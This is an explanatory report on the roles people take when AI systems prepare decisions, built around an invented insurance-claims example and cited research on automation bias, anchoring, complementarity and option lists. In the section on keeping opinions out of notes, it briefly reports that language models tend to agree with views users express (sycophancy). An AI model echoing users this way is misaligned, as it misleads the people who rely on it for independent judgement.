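# Selecting, modifying, verifying and supplying context: what people do in AI-assisted decisions

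## Four things a person can do at a decision point

Many organisations now let an artificial intelligence (AI) system prepare a decision and leave part of the work to a person. For example, a bank's system scores a loan application before a loan officer sees it, or a language model, an AI that produces text, drafts a reply to a complaint and an employee sends it. The person's role varies a good deal, and so do the skills it requires and the mistakes that get through.

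A decision point is a step in a workflow where a person can choose, change, stop or inform an AI output before it takes effect. In an invented example, an insurer's AI reads the file on each claim and proposes to pay in full, pay a stated amount, or refuse. It does this for 1,000 claims a week and gets 900 right. Of the 100 errors, 40 come from facts missing from the file. For example, the AI refuses a claim for a burst pipe because the policy excludes empty houses, and nobody has noted the phone call in which the customer explained that her son was living there. In the other 60, the file held what the AI needed, but the proposal was still wrong. The insurer can put a claims handler to work at several points before the payment or refusal letter goes out.

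At a decision point, a person can do four things. Supplying context means giving the AI facts, goals or constraints it lacks. Selecting means choosing one of several options the AI proposes, or accepting or rejecting its suggestions one by one. Modifying means changing an AI output, such as a number, a text or a plan, before anyone uses it. Verifying means judging whether an output is correct and fit to use.

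| Role | What the person receives | What the person returns | Who has the last word | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying context | The case, sometimes with a question from the AI | Facts, goals or constraints | The AI, unless a person acts again later | The handler adds a note of the phone call and the AI works out its proposal with it |
| Selecting | Several options, or a run of suggestions | A choice, or a yes or no to each | The person, within what is on offer | The AI lists three possible payouts and the handler picks one |
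| Modifying | One finished output | A changed version | The person | The AI proposes €2,400 and the handler lowers it to €1,900 |
| Verifying | One output and, ideally, the evidence behind it | A verdict: release or stop | The person, on whether it goes out | The handler compares a proposed refusal with the policy and releases or holds it |

Some of these roles give a person more control over the outcome than others. A handler who selects can only pick from the options the AI puts forward, so she can't choose the correct payout if it isn't on the list. A handler who verifies can stop a bad refusal, but the claim then still needs a decision. If she replaces the AI's output with her own decision, that is an override. A handler who supplies context may never see the outcome, although the fact she typed in determined it.

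The choice of role matters because checking proposals against the file can correct only some of the insurer's errors. Suppose a handler checks every proposal, corrects all 60 errors that the file reveals and introduces no new ones. The insurer now decides 960 claims correctly. The remaining 40 stay wrong because the handler is reading the same incomplete file as the AI. More time or better training in checking would not help with those, because correcting them requires someone who knows about the phone call.

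This four-way division is provisional, and the categories overlap. A handler who rejects an output has both verified it, by judging the proposal wrong, and selected, by choosing "no" over "yes". Someone who corrects a figure in a draft has presumably checked it first. A sentence typed into a chat window modifies the output if the AI just copies it in, and supplies context if the AI reasons from it. One handler may do all four things to one claim within five minutes. The division is still useful to designers because using it requires them to decide what the handler will see at each step and what the insurer wants back.

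### What "human in the loop" leaves open

People commonly describe all four roles as keeping a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data among the activities the term covers. They trace it to three areas. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises a grave action. In machine learning, it is someone whose responses help train the next version of the model. An insurer that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

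In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call human-in-the-loop terminology "vexingly ambiguous". In their examples, it covers both an annotator who keeps supplying labels that a learning system requests and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation but may never intervene. They propose to sort such cases by the person's causal role. A person is a gate if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and a switch if it runs by default but they can step in to stop or change it. A handler at an insurer is a gate if no payment goes out until she clicks "approve", however routine the click. She is a switch if payments go out at five o'clock unless she objects. The difference affects who has the last word, because a handler who does nothing blocks the payment if she is a gate and lets it through if she is a switch.

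Knowing that a handler is at a gate does not settle which role she has. She may be choosing among payouts, editing an amount or checking a refusal, and she may be doing it without paying attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate someone passes as a matter of routine supplies no oversight at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses related terms, placing people "in" the loop when they approve each decision, "on" it when they monitor and handle exceptions, and "over" it when they set objectives and review overall performance. These terms describe how closely someone follows the system. A person "in" the loop can still approve each decision either by verifying it or by picking the first of three options. The person's role is just as unclear when AI agents request approval during a task, and legal texts add their own definitions.

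### Where the division comes from

Psychologists were dividing judgement into separate tasks long before today's AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared predictions by clinicians with those by statistical formulas, and the formulas did well. Sawyer's 1966 review distinguished collecting information from combining it, which Meehl's comparison had not done. For example, a clinician can interview a patient, and a formula can then weigh the information from the interview. Sawyer also looked at studies in which clinicians had information that the formula lacked, such as from interviews, and still found no evidence in the clinicians' favour.

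In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) explained the pattern by saying that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". His data came from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. A sum that gave equal weight to a student's test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college correlated .48 with the faculty's later ratings. The admissions committee's average rating correlated .19, although Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. He limited the claim to cases where the person and the formula work from the same codable facts, so it does not cover information such as a phone call that nobody has written down. Together with Sawyer's result, though, it gives a reason to treat supplying context as a separate role, because a person may know something valuable and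 still do better to supply it than to weigh it unaided.

Engineering research on automation divides the work more finely. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) split control of a system into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people worked through simulations in which the automation sometimes failed. They benefited most when the computer did the implementing, but only while it worked. After a failure, people who had not been implementing recovered less well. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone. Leaving the selection to the computer reduced workload and improved people's grasp of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. These were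 fast-moving control tasks, very different from work in a claims office, so the individual results may not carry over. The experiment does show that automation can help or hurt depending on which function the computer takes over, and that sharing a function is not automatically safer than giving it to the person or the computer alone.

The list changes again with text, because a person can rewrite the AI's output. Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers on AI-assisted writing and found five forms of involvement. In guiding, people supply context by setting a length, giving keywords or marking important passages. In selecting or rating, they choose among finished texts. Post-editing and interactive editing are both modifying, though in interactive editing the model revises the rest of the text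 after each change. In the fifth form, the person starts writing and the model makes suggestions along the way, which combines selecting and modifying.

That list has no separate form for checking. Yet when Cheng and colleagues showed 16 people mock-ups of all five forms, most wanted at least to proofread the result or to "have the final say". The omission is understandable in research on writing tools, which assumes that anyone who edits a text has read it. That assumption is riskier in an office where people process hundreds of texts a week. Ding and Chan (2023), in *Mapping the Design Space of Interactions in Human-AI Text Co-creation Tasks*, later grouped the five forms by whether the person and the AI go back and forth. Guiding, selecting and post-editing take one pass, while the other two run in rounds. In those two, the AI may change the text again after the person corrects it, so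 a designer has to decide when the person's version becomes final.

### What researchers have studied

The evidence is lopsided. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviewed 105 papers, selected from 3,412 and published between 2013 and June 2023, in which people made complete decisions with AI help. It recorded what the person and the AI each did, and in what order. This gave 131 sequences because some experiments had several versions.

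In 67 of the 131, the AI's answer appeared together with the case, so people had no chance to form their own view first. In 28, people made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In 25, they had to ask for the AI's help, and in 16, the AI offered only side information, such as a risk category. In 6, the AI gathered information from the person step by step. In 9, either the person or the AI could delegate the decision to the other. Only 9 let the person adjust the AI's output or inputs, and in some of those the adjustment didn't affect the case at hand because the researchers kept it for improving the model later. The patterns overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 131.

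Most of this research concerns people who accept or reject one finished answer, sometimes after making their own judgement first, which combines verifying and selecting. Modifying and supplying context hardly appear. In the review, 60 of the 108 decision tasks used people without expertise in the subject, and researchers simulated the AI in 39 of the 105 studies. Error rates from such experiments may therefore not apply to an insurer with experienced handlers.

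Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, examined 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which language models supported human decisions, most often in medicine. They found 17 roles given to the model, which only partly determine what the person does. A model may serve as a second opinion, argue against a decision already made, grade another model's output, or break a problem into steps for the user. Someone who asks for a second opinion already has an answer and is using the model to check it, whereas usually the person checks the model's answer. If the instructions forbid the model to give a definite answer, as in the "implicit reasoner" role, the user has no answer to accept or edit. If the model must fit its advice to the user's preferences, the user usually has to state them first.

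Chappidi and colleagues also ran clinical diagnostic cases with the model in different roles, and found that the role can change the model's output. A company that moves its AI from proposing decisions to criticising the handlers' decisions should therefore measure the AI's accuracy again. Neither review sorts its papers by which of the four roles the person takes, so the counts are a rough guide to how much evidence there is for each role.

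### Automation bias, anchoring, private information and complementarity

Four concepts recur in this research, whatever role the person has. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a driver may follow a navigation system into a street that a sign marks as closed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) locates this bias in data by sorting decisions according to whether the person's unaided judgement, the AI and the final decision were each right. Automation bias appears in the cases where the person was right but the AI and the final decision were wrong. An insurer cannot identify these cases in its files unless it records what claims handlers would have decided without the AI.

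Anchoring is the influence of a first number or draft on the judgement that follows it. A seller who asks €9,000 for a used car tends to get higher offers than one who asks €7,000 for the same car, even from buyers who know something about cars. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are likewise more inclined to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

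With anchoring, unlike automation bias, a person may check the AI's answer quite hard and still adjust too little. People can also anchor on their own first judgment. Campagner and colleagues associate this "self-anchoring" with cases where someone starts out wrong, sees a correct AI answer and stays wrong. Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer, as 28 of the sequences in the review by Gomez and colleagues did, protects them from anchoring on that answer but not from self-anchoring.

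Private information is relevant facts that the person has and the AI does not. For example, a host planning dinner knows that one guest is allergic to nuts, but the recipe app does not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the related term "information asymmetry" for cases in which people have additional contextual knowledge. A missing fact is private information only if the person has it. Some of the insurer's 40 claims with incomplete files will depend on a call that a handler took and can describe from memory. Others will depend on something that only the customer knows, so someone has to ring the customer.

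Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Campagner and colleagues, who also call it synergy, set two conditions. The final decision must be right more often than the AI's answer, and more often than the person's unaided judgement. The gain over the AI is the number of AI errors the person corrects minus the number of correct outputs the person makes wrong. If a handler corrects 30 of the 100 errors made by the insurer's AI but wrongly changes 45 of its 900 correct proposals, the insurer ends up with 885 correct decisions, 15 fewer than the AI reached alone. To test the second condition, the insurer would have to find out how many claims its handlers get right without AI.

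Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers have rarely seen anyone meet this standard, and *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a large AI advantage can worsen the outcome, because people then correct the AI less. They also found that pairs can succeed despite automation bias, provided the person and the AI tend to err on different cases.

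Adding a person to an AI is therefore no reason to expect complementarity. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) recommends naming its concrete source in advance, for example access to different information. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues identify two sources, differences in what the partners know and differences in what they are good at. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models an ideal decision-maker who always gives the AI's answer its proper weight. She never does worse for having the AI, but she gains less from it the more its information overlaps with her own. Real handlers weigh advice less well, but overlap still limits what they can add. A handler who has only the file and reads it much as the AI does will tend to miss the same errors,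 while one who remembers the phone call can correct a claim that could not have been settled from the file alone.

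## Supplying context the AI lacks

A handler who remembers a phone call first has to notice that it is missing from the file. She can then add it so that the AI takes it into account, or keep it to herself and correct the AI's proposal afterwards.

### Getting a missing fact to the AI

The insurer can start with past claims that it decided wrongly. For each, a reviewer asks whether a careful person could have got it right from the file alone. If so, the AI made poor use of what it had, and extra facts would probably not have helped. If not, the reviewer writes down what was missing. It may be a fact, such as the son living in the house. It may be a goal, such as paying small claims quickly after a big storm rather than arguing about receipts. Or it may be a constraint, such as a court order that freezes payments to a customer. Goals are the easiest to miss because the staff all know them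 and don't write them in claim files.

The insurer then has to work out who has the missing item. A handler may remember the call, but the storm policy comes from a manager and the legal department has the court order. Sometimes only the customer knows who was in the house. Asking handlers to "add any relevant context" will not bring in the court order. If the item is already in another database, a software link will supply it more reliably than someone's memory.

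The form in which people pass the item on depends on what it is.

| Form | What it suits | Example at the insurer | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured field | Facts that matter in many claims | "Was anyone living in the house? Yes / no / unknown" | An unusual fact has no field |
| Free note | Unusual facts about one claim | "Customer rang on 3 May. Son has lived there since March" | The note is vague, or mixes facts with opinions |
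| Standing instruction | Goals and constraints that apply to every claim | "After a storm, do not refuse claims under €500 for lack of a receipt" | The instruction goes out of date, or repeats what the AI already has |
| Answer to the AI's question | Facts whose importance the person may not recognise | Before proposing a refusal, the AI asks who was living in the house | The AI does not ask, or asks so often that people answer carelessly |

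A structured field should distinguish "no" from "unknown". Otherwise the AI may treat an empty box as an empty house.

Finally, the insurer should check that the AI used what it received. A mention of the phone call in the AI's explanation is weak evidence, because a language model can mention a fact that didn't affect its answer. A better check is to run the same claim several times with the note and several times without it, since answers vary between runs, and compare the proposals. This check is most informative on claims where the note ought to reverse the decision. If the AI still refuses the burst-pipe claim after reading that the son was living there, it isn't using the note properly.

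### Broken legs and biopsy slides

The classic argument for letting a person depart from a formula comes from Meehl's 1954 book. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the formula. Researchers now call this a broken-leg case, in which a person knows a rare fact that the formula omits and that more or less settles the matter. Broken legs are too rare in records of cinema visits for anyone to estimate their weight, but the observer can tell without an estimate that the man will probably stay home.

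Many facts seem to justify overriding a formula but don't. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, looked at studies in which people saw a formula's output and could try to improve on it. In the few settings that researchers had tried, people did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, researchers asked people to judge which baseball players had won an award and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Both experts and non-experts would have scored better by always applying that rule. The experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less often. They presumably knew many facts about individual players that gave them reasons to make exceptions.

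The other way to use private information is to put it into the formula. Hillel Einhorn argued for this in a 1972 paper, *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*. As Dawes and colleagues describe his study, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, on nine features and on overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a statistical formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly but significantly. The pathologists had found useful information in slides that no formula of the time could read, but they used it poorly when they judged overall severity.

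Some of the exceptions to the general success of formulas also come from medicine. In one study that Dawes and colleagues cite, an intensive care specialist predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The specialist had examined the patient and taken a history, so he may have known things that the score left out. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the formula could include such observations too. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted better than doctors which patients would survive to leave hospital.

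Einhorn's method requires facts that recur, because a statistical formula needs many past cases to set a weight. An insurer could ask handlers to rate how old the damage in each photograph looks, then use past claims to set the weight of that rating. It could not do this for a rare fact such as a broken leg, so with a traditional formula, the person who knows about the leg has to override the result. A language model, however, can read a free-text note about a fact that no one anticipated and work out the consequences. The handler can therefore give the model even a one-off fact, although the insurer still has to test whether the model weights it correctly.

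In a more recent test of the value of private information, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists received an AI's predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. According to an abstract of the study reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the predictions helped so little because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own information and did not account for the correlation between the two.

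Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fact-checking and traced the low weight people gave the AI mainly to overconfidence. People overestimated the accuracy of their own information more than they underestimated the AI's. A handler who vividly remembers a phone call may likewise exaggerate how much it proves, even though she is right that the AI lacks that information.

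### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists' other mistake, ignoring the correlation, can make a useful AI harmful. Suppose a handler and an AI each use the same plumber's invoice to estimate a repair, and both arrive at €2,400. The agreement may make her more confident. But if the plumber overcharged, both estimates are too high for the same reason, and the AI's estimate has given her almost no new information.

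*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out how much harm this mistake does. In its model, a person and an AI each have some of the many small clues about an unknown quantity, such as the true cost of a repair, and each averages the clues they have. λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how reliable she and the AI each are, but she treats the AI's answer as if it rested on entirely separate evidence. The paper's term for this is correlation neglect.

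Let h be the precision of the person's information, a the precision of the AI's, and b the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, for example from the average cost of such repairs. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means less error. The expected squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (b + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (b + a)
- person with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = b + h + a

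The term 1 / T is the error she would have if the evidence were separate. The other term is the error the overlap adds. Some of that added error is unavoidable, because shared clues contain less information than separate ones, and the rest comes from counting the shared clues twice.

Setting all three precisions to 1 makes the person and the AI equally good, each with an error of 0.50 alone. The formulas then give these errors for the two together:

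| Overlap | If the person allows for the overlap | If she ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

With little overlap, the mistake does almost no harm. At 75% overlap, it cancels the whole benefit of having the AI, and at 90% the person would do better without looking at the AI's answer.

More generally, if the overlap is below one half, a person does better with even a weak AI than alone. Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (b + h)(2λ − 1). With b and h at 1 and an overlap of 70%, that threshold is 0.8, so an AI much less precise than the person makes her decisions worse. As the AI becomes more precise, it eventually does better alone than with her, because she keeps double counting. This assumes she never learns to allow for the overlap. The model is also theoretical and makes simplifying assumptions,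 such as clues of equal quality, and its authors say researchers still need to measure overlap in real work.

Context that a person supplies to the AI can be counted twice. Once the handler has entered a note about the phone call, the AI's proposal draws on the call too, so her information and the AI's overlap more. If the AI raises the payout because of the call and she then raises it again for the same reason, the customer gets the benefit twice. She should either give the AI a fact or adjust for it herself, but not both. To do that, she has to see which facts the proposal already reflects, especially if a colleague wrote the note.

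### Adjusting for what only the person knows

People who know a fact the AI lacks, and don't share it with the AI, have to decide how far to adjust its answer. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that most people simply form their own prediction and average it with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

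In an invented example, an algorithm predicts that a station café will sell 100 sandwiches on Friday. The manager's own guess is 80, so she averages the two and orders 90. The following week the algorithm again predicts 100, but she has heard about a rail strike that will reduce sales by 50. Her own guess drops to 30, and she orders the average, 65. If the algorithm is right about ordinary Fridays, she should have ordered 100 in the first week and 50 in the second. Because she always averages, she changes the algorithm's prediction even when she has nothing to add, and changes it too little when she knows something it doesn't take into account.

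Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this online by asking people to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average in this way, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. That reduced error by 25%, presumably because people could now tell which of their facts the algorithm lacked. The largest reduction, 34%, came from an intervention that steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to change the prediction.

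For the insurer, this mostly affects the question on the screen. If the question is "What would you pay?", the handler may make her own full estimate and then average it with the AI's. She is more likely to focus on the phone call if the question is "What do you know that the AI did not use, and how much does it change the amount?" If her answer is "nothing", she has no reason to change the amount. The insurer might also limit how much she can change it, and can use past decisions to test statistically whether handlers have any useful private information.

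None of these experiments used a current language model to compare telling the AI a missing fact with adjusting its answer, so they don't settle which is better. The older evidence favours telling the AI when many facts have to be weighed together, as with the nine features on the slides. Adjusting the answer makes more sense when the system has no way to receive the fact, or when the effect is as easy to quantify as a known number of lost sales. Telling the AI also leaves a record, so the next handler to open the claim doesn't depend on a colleague's memory.

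### What people leave out

Both routes assume that the person recognises the relevant fact. A large medical trial shows how often non-experts fail to. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people in the UK a written scenario to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or what they already knew.

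When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models at choosing what to do, and significantly better at naming conditions.

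In the conversation transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read a random 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Missing context was therefore a problem, but the larger loss came afterwards, when people left the model's correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were barely better than chance at telling which to keep.

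Similar information also sometimes produced different advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting from a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The three models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. But a better model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. A patient may not realise that it matters how suddenly a headache started, just as a policyholder may not realise that her son's stay affects a claim for a burst pipe. Handlers know the policies, which should help, but they may be just as poor at noticing what they take for granted.

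An AI that asks questions can make up for some of this, although researchers have seldom tested it. It should ask when a plausible answer would change its proposal. If the policy excludes empty houses and the file doesn't show whether anyone lived there, the claim depends on that fact. The make of the pipe probably doesn't matter. The AI could list the assumptions behind a draft proposal, check which would reverse it if false, and ask only about those.

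The insurer can test this on old claims with known answers. It deletes a decisive fact from some files, leaves the others complete, and counts how often the AI asks questions in each group. An AI that never asks will guess when a fact is missing, while one that asks about every claim will score perfectly on the incomplete files but waste the handlers' time on the complete ones. Real handlers should answer the AI's questions in the test. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the models did better, and the results were only weakly related to those with real people.

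### Standing instructions

Some context is the same for every case, so people write it down once. Software developers do this for coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change programs. They put a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the project's folder to describe how the project works, which tools to use and what conventions to follow. Companies that build coding agents recommend these files, and more than 60,000 public projects have one.

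Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established set of real programming problems from popular projects. Four coding agents attempted the tasks, and automatic tests checked whether each solution worked. The agents worked with no file, with an AI-generated file or, on the 138 new tasks, with the developers' own file.

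The AI-generated files slightly lowered the success rate and raised the cost by 20% or more. The developers' files improved success by 2.4% on average, a difference small enough to be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%. The agents did act on the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. The files also led agents to run more tests and read more files. An organisation that checks only whether its AI follows instructions could therefore easily conclude that a useless file is working.

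One reason is that agents could find much of the content by exploring the project themselves. Many of the files contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview found the relevant files no sooner than agents without one. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the agent would not otherwise find, such as unusual conventions. Their experiment may understate the value of those requirements, because they had used an AI to rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which probably supplied much of the context that a hurried developer would leave out. Tests of whether code works also don't usually check whether it follows the house style.

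*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) looked more closely at why the files make so little difference. Khatri ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for a total of 288 scored runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs with no context, 56% with the whole file supplied from the start, and 56% with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. The corresponding rates for Codex were 59%, 57% and 53%. The study was too small to rule out modest effects. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points.

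His examination of near misses, solutions that failed only a few tests, is more informative. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. This was a poor design choice, and no hidden knowledge about the project would have prevented it. It is like the insurer's 60 errors where the file was sufficient, which more context doesn't fix.

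Khatri did find one sign of a file helping. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt on average. With the file it did so 2.4 times, and with the reference pages 1.7 times, and it finished about 24% sooner. This result rests on five tasks and was not statistically significant, but it makes sense, because an agent can find out how slow the tests are only by waiting for them.

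The insurer's standing instructions should pass the same test. A summary of the policy wording adds nothing if the AI already has the policy. The rule about small storm claims is worth including because it isn't in any document the AI can read. Each instruction also needs someone responsible for removing it when it no longer applies, or the AI will keep waiving the receipt requirement long after the storm.

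### Keeping opinions out of the facts

A free note often contains an opinion as well as a fact. "Customer rang, son living there, I think we should pay" gives the AI a piece of evidence and the answer the handler would like. Language models tend to agree with the views users express, which researchers call sycophancy, and Chappidi and colleagues list it among the concerns about using these models in decisions. If the AI then proposes to pay, the handler may take that as independent support for her opinion, when the AI could just be repeating it.

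Users can steer a model's answers without stating a view. Several people in the trial by Bean and colleagues asked mainly closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed the answers they could get. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term in the user's message that had little to do with the case (in one, "Saudi Arabia"). Similarly, a claims handler who asks whether a claim might be fraudulent will probably get an answer about fraud.

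The simplest precaution is to separate facts from opinion on the form. The handler enters what happened and how she knows it in a field that the AI receives, and her own view in another that it does not. The second field also records her judgement from before she saw the AI's proposal. To measure the problem, the insurer can run a sample of claims three times with the same facts, once with no opinion, once with a note in favour of paying and once with a note against. Any systematic difference between the proposals comes from the opinion.

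### What the notes are worth

Suppose the insurer now asks handlers to add notes to claims before the AI makes its proposals. The notes fix 27 of the 40 errors that came from missing facts. The other 13 remain because nobody at the insurer knows the missing fact, or because the handler who knows it doesn't realize it matters. The 60 errors that the AI made despite having the facts also remain. The notes introduce errors in 5 claims that the AI had previously got right. In one of these, a handler notes that the customer sounded nervous, and the AI proposes refusing a justified payment. The insurer therefore decides 900 + 27 − 5 = 922 claims correctly, 22 more than before.

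The insurer is more likely to hear about the 27 than the 5, because handlers remember the claims they rescued with their notes, while a wrongly refused customer may give up. To count both, the insurer has to run the AI with and without the notes on a sample of all claims, including those it was already getting right. Those claims matter because they are so numerous. If the notes misled the AI in just 3% of the 900, the 27 new errors would cancel the whole gain. Requiring handlers to write a note on every claim would make such errors more likely, since most claims have nothing missing and the notes on them can only distract the AI.

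## Choosing among options the AI proposes

Notes help with facts missing from the file, but they don't help with the 60 claims that the insurer's AI gets wrong even when it has all the facts. On many of those, the right decision may have been the AI's second or third choice. If the AI lists several possible decisions, the handler can pick the right one, but on the other 900 claims she might pass over a correct first choice.

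The insurer offering such a list has to decide how many options to show, how to produce and order them, whether to add scores, and whether the handler may choose an option that isn't on the list.

### How many options to show

Coverage is the share of cases in which the right answer is on the list. A longer list raises coverage but also adds wrong options. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this trade-off with two imaginary decision-makers: an expert verifier, who always recognises the right answer if it is listed, and a random guesser, who picks from the list blindly. Only coverage limits the verifier, while longer lists make the guesser much less accurate. If the insurer's AI listed three decisions per claim and included the right one for 960 of 1,000 claims, the verifier would get 960 right and the guesser about 320. Real handlers fall somewhere in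 between, and the insurer has to test them to find out where.

The simplest design fixes the number of options, as in one test that showed people the AI's two most likely answers. The alternative lets the number vary with the AI's uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs in a trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the AI's three most likely answers, and some saw lists of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list on how often they contained the correct answer. In all three tasks, people with the varying lists were more accurate than people who always saw three options.

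The lists of varying length were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and they helped most when the AI was confident enough to offer only one. In the emotion task, a less efficient method lengthened the average list from 2.49 options to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. The lists did not consistently save time, and people naming emotions were fastest without one.

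The best length for a list of options depends on the people as well as the AI, and an organisation can look for it by experiment. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, using a computer game in which 1,600 people fought wildfires on a map of 100 squares. At each step, an AI trained on the game scored every burning square, and the player chose one to put out from those that scored close enough to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from allowing only the AI's choice to allowing any burning square. People did best with a setting near the restrictive end, where they did about 30% better than people playing unaided and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

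The range runs from the AI deciding alone to the person deciding alone, so a thorough search should find a setting that does at least as well on average as either. The insurer could run a similar trial on old claims with known answers, randomly giving handlers lists of different lengths. It should not count on the same result, since the gain over the AI was small and the task was a simple game.

### How conformal prediction builds a list

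Cresswell and colleagues built their varying lists with conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets the designer set the coverage in advance. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the common version, which has three steps. Suppose the insurer wants 96% coverage, and its AI gives each possible decision a probability.

1. The insurer takes 99 past claims for which it knows the right decision and which the AI did not learn from. For each, it calculates s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the AI gave to the right decision. A high s means that the right decision looked unlikely to the AI.
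2. It sorts the 99 values of s from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.96 = 96. Suppose that value is 0.93. This is the threshold.
3. For a new claim, the AI lists every decision for which 1 − p is 0.93 or less, which means every decision with a probability of at least 0.07. If it gives 0.70 to paying in full, 0.20 to paying €1,900, 0.06 to paying €1,500 and 0.04 to refusing, the handler sees the first two. If it gives 0.97 to paying in full, she sees only that.

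The method works because a new claim of the same kind as the old ones is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has a 96% chance of falling in the first 96, where the list contains the right decision. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are poor, but the lists are then longer.

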